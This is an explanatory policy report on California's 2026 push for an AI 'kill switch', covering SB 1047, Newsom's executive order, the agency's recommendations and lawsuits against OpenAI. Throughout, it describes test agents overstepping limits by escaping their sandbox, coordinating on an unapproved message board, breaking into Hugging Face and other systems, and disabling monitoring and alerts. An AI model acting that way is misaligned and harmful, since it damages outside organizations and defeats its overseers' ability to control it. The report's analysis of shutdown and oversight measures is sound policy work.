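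The duty began before training, so it would have covered models that a company never released. OpenAI's research prototype would probably have qualified, since it was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The duty did not cover copies that other people controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described it as applying to models that companies "directly control".

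Developers would also have had to write down the conditions for shutting a model down, publish a redacted version of the document, and show the attorney general the full version on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether the developer was complying. Before using the switch, the developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

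The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to have their own way to shut down the machines a major customer used to train or run its models. A cloud company could then have acted if the developer did not, although the bill did not specify when it should.

SB 1047 did not give any state official a kill switch. The attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the law and asked a court for an injunction, but that process is slow compared with an attack that lasts a few days.

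### The veto and the return of the idea

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) never mentions the shutdown rule. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

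He was also worried about the industry. Earlier that month he had said at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that the bill could have "a chilling effect", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Start-ups, large technology companies and several Democrats in the House of Representatives opposed the bill.

After the veto, the kill switch dropped out of Newsom's plans for almost two years. He convened a group of experts to propose workable rules. Their report supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, as eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* pointed out. SB 53, which drew on that report, does not require one either.

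The idea returned in paragraph 3(c) of the order. Kuang calls this a "change of tune" and attributes it to growing public alarm. Newsom's position has changed less than the headlines implied. He had rejected a large bill that included a shutdown rule, without saying what he thought of the rule, and in 2026 he asked whether such a rule would work.

Newsom's order does not explain the change, and it mentions neither SB 1047 nor the veto. In his September press release, he justifies acting by citing federal inaction and AI chief executives who "are begging for regulation". The release also cites the recent incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

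Newsom's 2024 veto message makes the change easier to defend. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence. Two years later Congress had still not acted, and the hacks were evidence that a leading developer could lose control of its agents.

His other objections remain. Paragraph 3(c) also covers only frontier models, so it could create the same false sense of security about smaller ones. But the hacks also weaken his argument for regulating AI according to how companies use it. OpenAI was only testing the research prototype, not using it in a hospital or a power grid.

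### Four meanings of "kill switch"

People use "kill switch" for at least four different things.

| Meaning | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping one agent | That agent's run | Other agents, and anything the agent left behind | Staff running the test, or an automatic monitor |
| Stopping every running copy of a model | All work with the model, including customers' | Other models, and copies outside the developer's control | The developer |
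| Cutting a data center's connections | Traffic between the models and the outside world | The models, with their access to internal systems | The developer or the data center's operator |
| A shutdown ordered by the state | Whatever the state's order names | Anything outside the state's reach | An agency or court, acting through the company |

The order's text, published by the State of California, leaves all four open. The words "for frontier models" suggest a switch for a whole model rather than for one agent, but they allow either. The press release describes an emergency shutoff that companies would develop, so the governor's office apparently expects the companies to hold it. Ruskin (2026) likewise assumed in *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options* that the operators of a rogue model would disable it. A law could still let the state order a company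 to use its own switch.

The order also does not specify whether the switch must work on models still in training, what would justify using it, or who could turn a model back on. SB 1047 covered training and required developers to put their conditions for a shutdown in writing, but it had no rule about restarting either.

A state without a kill switch can still try to halt a company's work through the courts. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging that the company had failed to assess and publicize the risks of ChatGPT, according to Daily Bruin's *Gavin Newsom's executive order increases AI oversight, proposes 'kill switch'* (2026).

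### How much of the Hugging Face hack could a switch have prevented?

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack runs from 02:28 Universal Time on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. To stop any part of the attack, someone had to notice the agents, decide to stop them and do so within about four and a half days, or within about 50 hours to keep them out of Hugging Face's own servers. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, almost six days after the last recorded action.

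The table assumes a perfect switch that stops all the agents at once. The percentages come from the daily totals in the reconstruction, which add up to 17,613 actions.

| Time of shutdown | What OpenAI knew | Recorded actions prevented | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were using a message board | All | No attack, if the tests stayed off |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | All | No attack, if the tests stayed off |
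| End of 9 July | Unaware of the escape | 79% | No break-in at Hugging Face |
| End of 10 July | Unaware | 72% | No break-in at Hugging Face |
| End of 11 July | Unaware | 29% | No theft of source code |
| End of 12 July | Unaware | 6% | No theft of source code |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Suspicious activity on its own systems | None | Less damage inside OpenAI |

Fortune reported that most of the actions failed, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the harm. Even a late shutdown can prevent something important if the attack is still under way. A shutdown at the end of 12 July would have prevented only 6 percent of the actions, but the agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code in the following hour.

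OpenAI's staff had no alarm in the second week of July, but the company believes its current monitoring would have raised one more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had acted on that alarm, they could have prevented the break-in without a special switch by ending the ExploitGym runs, as they did on 19 July.

OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), is harder to excuse. OpenAI left the tests running after the alert of 27 June. It interrupted them after the outage of 4 July but resumed them on 7 July, as CyberScoop reported, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

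OpenAI had therefore already done what a kill switch is supposed to do, days before the attack. The attack happened because the company restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. A law that required a kill switch but set no conditions for restarting would not have prevented that.

### Which kind of switch would have worked?

Stopping only some of the agents would probably have slowed the attack without ending it. Many test runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and the number of recorded actions then fell by about half. But the remaining agents still had the stolen credentials and the message board, and they went on to explore Hugging Face's internal network and take its source code.

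Stopping every copy of the research prototype would have removed about 95 percent of the attacking agents but left those running on GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, agents running on a third model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the software service. A kill switch for a single model can therefore be too narrow when agents running on different models share tools and notes.

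Cutting the research environment's connections would have ended the attack on Hugging Face immediately, since the models ran on OpenAI's systems. Any program they had left on an outside machine might have kept running, but without a model to direct it. Cutting the connections would have done little about the 19 July intrusion, which took place inside OpenAI's network.

The state was in the worst position to act. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible. California could hardly have ordered OpenAI to shut anything down before 20 July, when OpenAI itself realized its model was responsible. By then the state could only have sped up the last of the cleanup. A state-held switch would depend on fast incident reports, which SB 53 probably did not require in this case.

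### The January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic learned of this break-in six to eight months after it happened. Opus 4.6 had long since read the outside organization's data, changed its settings, and stopped when it ran out of computing allowance. A switch that Anthropic's staff had to decide to use would therefore not have prevented any of this, however fast it was. Shutting the model down in August would also have been too late.

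A simpler switch might have prevented the incident. The model repeatedly tried to end the test, but the stop command did not work. A basic check of that command beforehand might have exposed the error.

This supports the second half of paragraph 3(c), which asks for continuing verification that the switch works. But a verifier looking for an emergency shutoff for frontier models could easily overlook an ordinary command that ends a test. The Legislature would have to define the switch broadly enough to include such commands, or require developers to test them separately.

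### A tested procedure and clear authority

The best reason to require a kill switch is that companies would have to prepare to use it. In July, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after its alert, and agents read 956 stored secrets in the meantime. Staff presumably spent some of that time working out what the alert meant. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute ended every run and isolated its machines within about an hour of noticing its own incident. It had far fewer agents to stop, so the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, but it shows how quickly staff can act when they are ready to stop everything.

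Preparation would also have helped with the slower part of the cleanup. OpenAI said it had shut down all work involving the prototype's family by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July. A company cannot switch off every copy of a model without knowing where they are all running, so it would need an accurate list to pass a regular test of the switch.

Clear authority to shut a model down matters as much as the engineering. Jason Goldman, an adviser to the Governor of California and a former White House chief digital officer, counts "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance. OpenAI could have shut down the test on 27 June, and the harder problem was that no rule required anyone to. SB 1047's written shutdown conditions might have provided one, but the bill let each developer choose its own, and a company could have set them so high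 that an unapproved message board would not count.

OpenAI is addressing both problems with a planned tool for halting evaluations across the company and new rules on who may stop or restart a run. It is also building an automatic stop for unanswered alerts, which would help most at night or on weekends, when the decision might otherwise wait.

Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the "AI Kill Switch Act" in Congress, used the Hugging Face hack to argue for a switch "before disaster strikes" (Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*). The hack doesn't support his argument well, because OpenAI noticed it too late. His argument fits better with an attack that someone discovers while it is still going on, as happened in the UK test. An attack that lasted weeks would also leave more time to use a switch.

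### Reasons to doubt a switch

Valerie Sizemore, co-leader of Stop AI, a group that seeks to disrupt AI development, doubts that anyone would use a switch in time. She told the Daily Bruin that people rely on AI too much to recognize when it has gone too far. OpenAI's decision on 27 June supports her prediction, whatever the reason for it. The UK case is evidence against it, since staff there stopped the test almost as soon as they saw the problem. Sizemore would prefer California to seek an injunction like Florida's.

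People could hesitate to shut down a released model because customers may depend on it for their daily work, and some may use it to defend their computers. Hugging Face's security system, for example, uses AI models to sort through warning signs. A shutdown during an attack could leave other organizations less able to protect themselves.

Disruption to customers would have been a poor excuse for not using a kill switch in July. Only a small number of OpenAI employees used the research prototype, according to CyberScoop, so OpenAI could have stopped most of the attacking agents without affecting customers. Shutting down GPT-5.6 Sol would have been much more disruptive if the company had shut down customers' copies along with those under test. A developer with only an all-or-nothing switch might reasonably be reluctant to use it, so the law would work better if it also required a way to stop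 one test or one group of agents.

No developer can switch off copies it does not control. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it thought the attacker might be using a model that anyone can download. If that had been true, the model's developer could not have shut it off. SB 1047's rule for data centers would have covered some of these copies, but only where a customer was using enough computing power to train a frontier model. Someone running a downloaded or stolen model on fewer machines could have avoided the rule.

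Sanford Williams, a lecturer at UCLA's law school, considers a kill switch a promising step that might reduce the damage from AI, but he thinks the federal government must regulate AI. A federal law would reach developers and data centers in every state, but it would have the same difficulty with a copy running abroad.

### Limits on what agents may do

The CalMatters opinion piece that the Santa Monica Daily Press carried in October proposes that California go further than a kill switch and "make delegated authority a first-class part of AI safety". Delegated authority means the permissions and decision-making power that a person or organization gives an AI system so that it can act without approval at every step. The piece cites the agents' message board as a sign of the problem, because OpenAI had never intended the agents to have a way to coordinate.

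Unlike a kill switch, limits on an agent's authority apply before anyone has noticed a problem. For instance, a developer might allow an agent to attack one practice target but require a person's approval before it contacts any other system. Such limits could also make it easier to establish who was responsible for an agent's actions.

But written limits would not have been enough at OpenAI, where many agents attacked Hugging Face despite recognizing that it was outside their assignment. Enforcing the limits would have required technical controls that worked even when an agent ignored its instructions, and the sandbox's controls had failed.

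Written limits might have done more in the tests at Irregular, where Anthropic's instructions did not restrict where Claude could look for the flag. But in Anthropic's later experiments with Claude Mythos 5, the effect of a reminder of such limits faded within a few turns, so a developer would have to keep repeating the limits or enforce them some other way.

Tighter permissions also make agents less useful. OpenAI's agents escaped through the internal software service, which the company had left open to them because they needed to install programs.

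## What has come of the order's demands?

The recommendations Newsom asked for came out on 18 November 2026, two days after the order's deadline. They cover all four of his points and add several more, including giving the state the power to shut down a dangerous model directly. The Legislature would still have to turn them into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January.

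Two lawsuits claim that OpenAI is responsible for the Hugging Face hack under laws that were already in force. Advocates brought the first, reported on 29 September, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second on 16 November. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December.

### The four advisers

The order told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts. On 23 September, the Governor of California named four:

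- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years before he joined the White House as its first chief digital officer. He sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity.
- Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, who studies AI alignment and how to design laws and regulation for AI.
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
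- Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford University who studies the governance of new technology and once advised the US AI Safety Institute.

The group had 54 days until the deadline. Its members' published biographies show strong backgrounds in policy and governance but mention no career in computer security. The governor's office said the group would also talk to technical researchers.

All four praised the order or its aims when they joined. Nelson said the order addressed "not whether to govern AI, but how". The order allowed the agency to conclude that a proposal would not work, but these advisers were more likely to improve the proposals than to reject them.

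### What the agency recommended

The agency's report is called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It may well have reached Newsom on time, since the order set a deadline for sending him the recommendations but not for publishing them. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations briefly. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, lists more of them.

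| Point in the order | Recommendation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Verification organizations on site at large frontier developers | Mandatory independent testing through training, development and deployment, by auditors the state licenses | Adds licenses that the state can revoke |
| Independent verification of companies' safety documents | Baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, set by the state | The state decides what is adequate |
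| A kill switch, with continuing verification | Verified shutdown procedures at companies, plus a state power to order an immediate shutdown | Adds the state power |
| A wider definition of critical safety incidents | Wider reporting, within 48 hours instead of 15 days | Adds a much shorter deadline |

The recommendation on standards revives the idea of state-set safety standards, which the Legislature dropped from SB 813 in August. The state would set them with reference to national and international standards.

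The governor's office says these standards would apply to "all AI companies", whereas the order dealt with frontier developers. The wider scope would address Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, which he vetoed partly because it ignored smaller models. But start-ups with far less money for compliance would face the same duties as large companies, unless the Legislature scaled those duties to company size.

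### Licensed auditors

Under the agency's proposals, the state could revoke the license of an auditor that lacked expertise or grew too close to the companies. The agency also suggests that California consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers could not choose lenient ones.

At a Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR gave legislators a reason for the state to assign auditors to AI companies. He said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want to be invited back. METR had admitted something similar about its inquiry at OpenAI. State assignment would remove much of that pressure, but the state would need enough expertise to match auditors with companies.

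Another of the agency's proposals might weaken the audits. It would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service that would widen access to AI computing. Companies could not avoid a compulsory audit, but the surcharge would give them a reason to buy the cheapest one the law allowed.

### Shutdown and reporting

The order left open who would hold the kill switch. The agency would have companies hold it and require them to show that it works, while the state could order its use in an emergency. According to the Lost Coast Outpost, the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

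That power suits cases in which a company and the government both know of a danger but disagree about how serious it is. It would not have helped against the Hugging Face hack, which ended before OpenAI or the state knew whose agents were responsible.

The 48-hour deadline, shorter than the 72 hours in SB 1047, is more relevant to the summer's events. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If the new definition covered a takeover of a developer's own systems, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 7 July, the day it restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The 15-day deadline would have passed on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

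Google, which took about seven weeks to disclose Gemini's break-ins, would have had to tell the state by early August.

A report written within two days will often be wrong or incomplete, as OpenAI's first public statement on the hack was. Developers would need to be able to correct their reports later without being penalized for honest mistakes.

### Proposals that went beyond the order

Newsom had allowed the agency to add its own ideas. The most far-reaching one deals with recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its successor without human input. The agency wants the state to have the authority to cap such work, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

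This proposal stems more from the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September than from the summer's hacks, none of which involved a model designing another model. The disclosure rule would be easier to enforce than a cap. AI already writes much of the leading developers' code, so a regulator enforcing a cap would have to decide how little human involvement counts as none, and a company could stay under the limit by keeping a person nominally in charge.

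The agency also proposes to protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, as well as current staff. Covering contractors could matter for tests like the ones at Irregular, where the people best placed to notice a mistake may work for a contractor.

Newsom presented the recommendations in Washington and asked Congress and President Trump to adopt them or treat them as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but that statement does not endorse the shutdown power or the cap.

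### The special session and the next governor

On 17 September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI, but the plans described in November followed the regular calendar. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Becerra spoke of working with them from January.

A special session at that point would have added little time for debate, since the recommendations appeared less than three weeks before the Legislature's return. But it could have brought the rules into force sooner. Under the state constitution, an ordinary law passed early in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, while a law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. The Legislature can also avoid that delay in a regular session by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

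Newsom will have left office before most of this happens. Becerra says he wants to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". That phrase does not include compulsory audits or limits on self-improvement, so he may not push for the whole list. He will also inherit the order's two deadlines for the audit laws, 1 May and 1 December 2027, and could change them with his own order as long as he respected the later dates in the statutes.

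### The advocates' lawsuit

The lawsuits do not depend on any of these bills. The advocates sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The act punishes anyone who knowingly enters a computer system without permission. An owner or lessee of the system or its data who suffers damage or loss from the intrusion can also sue for compensation and a court order.

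The act was written for human intruders, and applying it to the hack raises a difficult question about what OpenAI knew. Many agents wrote that they had no authorization to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff did not learn of the attack until a week after it ended. A court would have to decide whether a company "knowingly" did something that only its software had identified as unauthorized. The advocates could point to the earlier warnings, though these concerned agents misusing an internal service, not entering another company's systems.

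Plaintiffs also have to show that they have standing to sue. Hugging Face would have the most obvious claim, since the agents broke into its servers and it paid for the cleanup, but its chief executive had praised OpenAI's cooperation. People whose data the agents opened would have a better claim than a group that was only alarmed by the hack.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Bonta avoided both difficulties by using broader laws. He announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court less than seven weeks later. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

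Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring when it did not. The second is public nuisance, a claim usually made about things like pollution that interfere with rights a whole community shares. He alleges that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it endangers any computer connected to the internet.

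In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the agents' independence does not excuse OpenAI. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

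The title page cites neither SB 53 nor any other law written for AI, probably because a state official had already said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The older laws have no such threshold, and Bonta does not have to prove that anyone was injured.

He also alleges attacks on targets other than Hugging Face, including databases of widely used software code, informational websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The gap looks bad for OpenAI, but how bad depends on what the other 50 or so cases involved, because a loss of control can be anything from a forbidden connection to a break-in.

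Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the state did not get the full list of incidents even by subpoena, which is a good argument for the reporting duty the agency recommends.

### What Bonta wants, and OpenAI's answer

The lawsuit asks the court to:

- Order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public.
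- Impose a civil penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law.
- Make OpenAI return money or property it obtained improperly.
- Make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading safety promise, the total could be far higher.

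The court order matters more because a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its tests or isolate them better, which Newsom's order cannot do. But the ruling would bind only OpenAI, and it might come long after the Legislature has acted.

OpenAI objects that Bonta has singled it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent inquiry and its stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

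The objection is partly fair, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into real companies, and Anthropic took far longer to notice. But it is a weak defense against the specific charges. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving and restarted the tests, and the company has acknowledged that it did not use its reasoning monitors on these evaluations.

OpenAI's newer safeguards may not settle the matter either. Boone notes that Bonta referred to an early October disclosure in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Better monitoring was one of the main remedies OpenAI had announced in August.

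Bonta's case has weak points of his own making. He writes that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI says its own alarm went off on 19 July, and that its responders then linked the alarm to the attack and told Hugging Face. The nuisance claim is also weak, because the known damage fell mainly on a few companies and the wider danger is a prediction. The claim about misleading statements looks stronger, since the court can compare OpenAI's promises with its later admissions.

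The case had barely begun by early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's answer was not due before mid-December.

### Pressure from other states

Other states had acted against OpenAI before California sued. In August, 15 of them demanded an explanation of the hack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Alabama, one of the 15, also issued a subpoena on 24 August. Its attorney general's office accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

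The attorneys general of both states are Republicans, so support for holding OpenAI responsible extends beyond California Democrats. Their announcements are less reliable on the facts. Pennsylvania's says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the main model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

### The federal promise to hire auditors

The federal government has taken up one of California's main demands through a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, eleven days after Newsom signed his order, President Trump and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

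*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

| Subject | Federal commitments | California's recommendations |
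|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Compulsory, if the Legislature agrees |
| Outside auditors | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Licensed, and possibly assigned, by the state |
| Standards | For internal controls, by 31 January 2027 | For safety, security and transparency, set by the state |
| Incident reports | Not among the dated commitments | Within 48 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | Not among the dated commitments | By the company, or by order of the state |

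The overlap is mostly in the hiring of auditors. Under the federal plan, the companies should have auditors four months before California publishes its criteria for recognizing them. But those auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against except the companies' own rules.

The two systems could also conflict, because an auditor hired in December might later fail California's tests of expertise or independence. The developer would have to replace that auditor or pay for a second one. California could avoid this by recognizing federal auditors who met its criteria, which would also give companies a reason to choose good auditors now.

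In the November announcement, Newsom said that Trump "leaves AI regulation up to the companies themselves". That overlooks the voluntary commitments made seven weeks earlier, though he has a point about enforcement. A company that breaks those commitments may face political pressure, but a court could penalize it for breaking a California law based on the recommendations.
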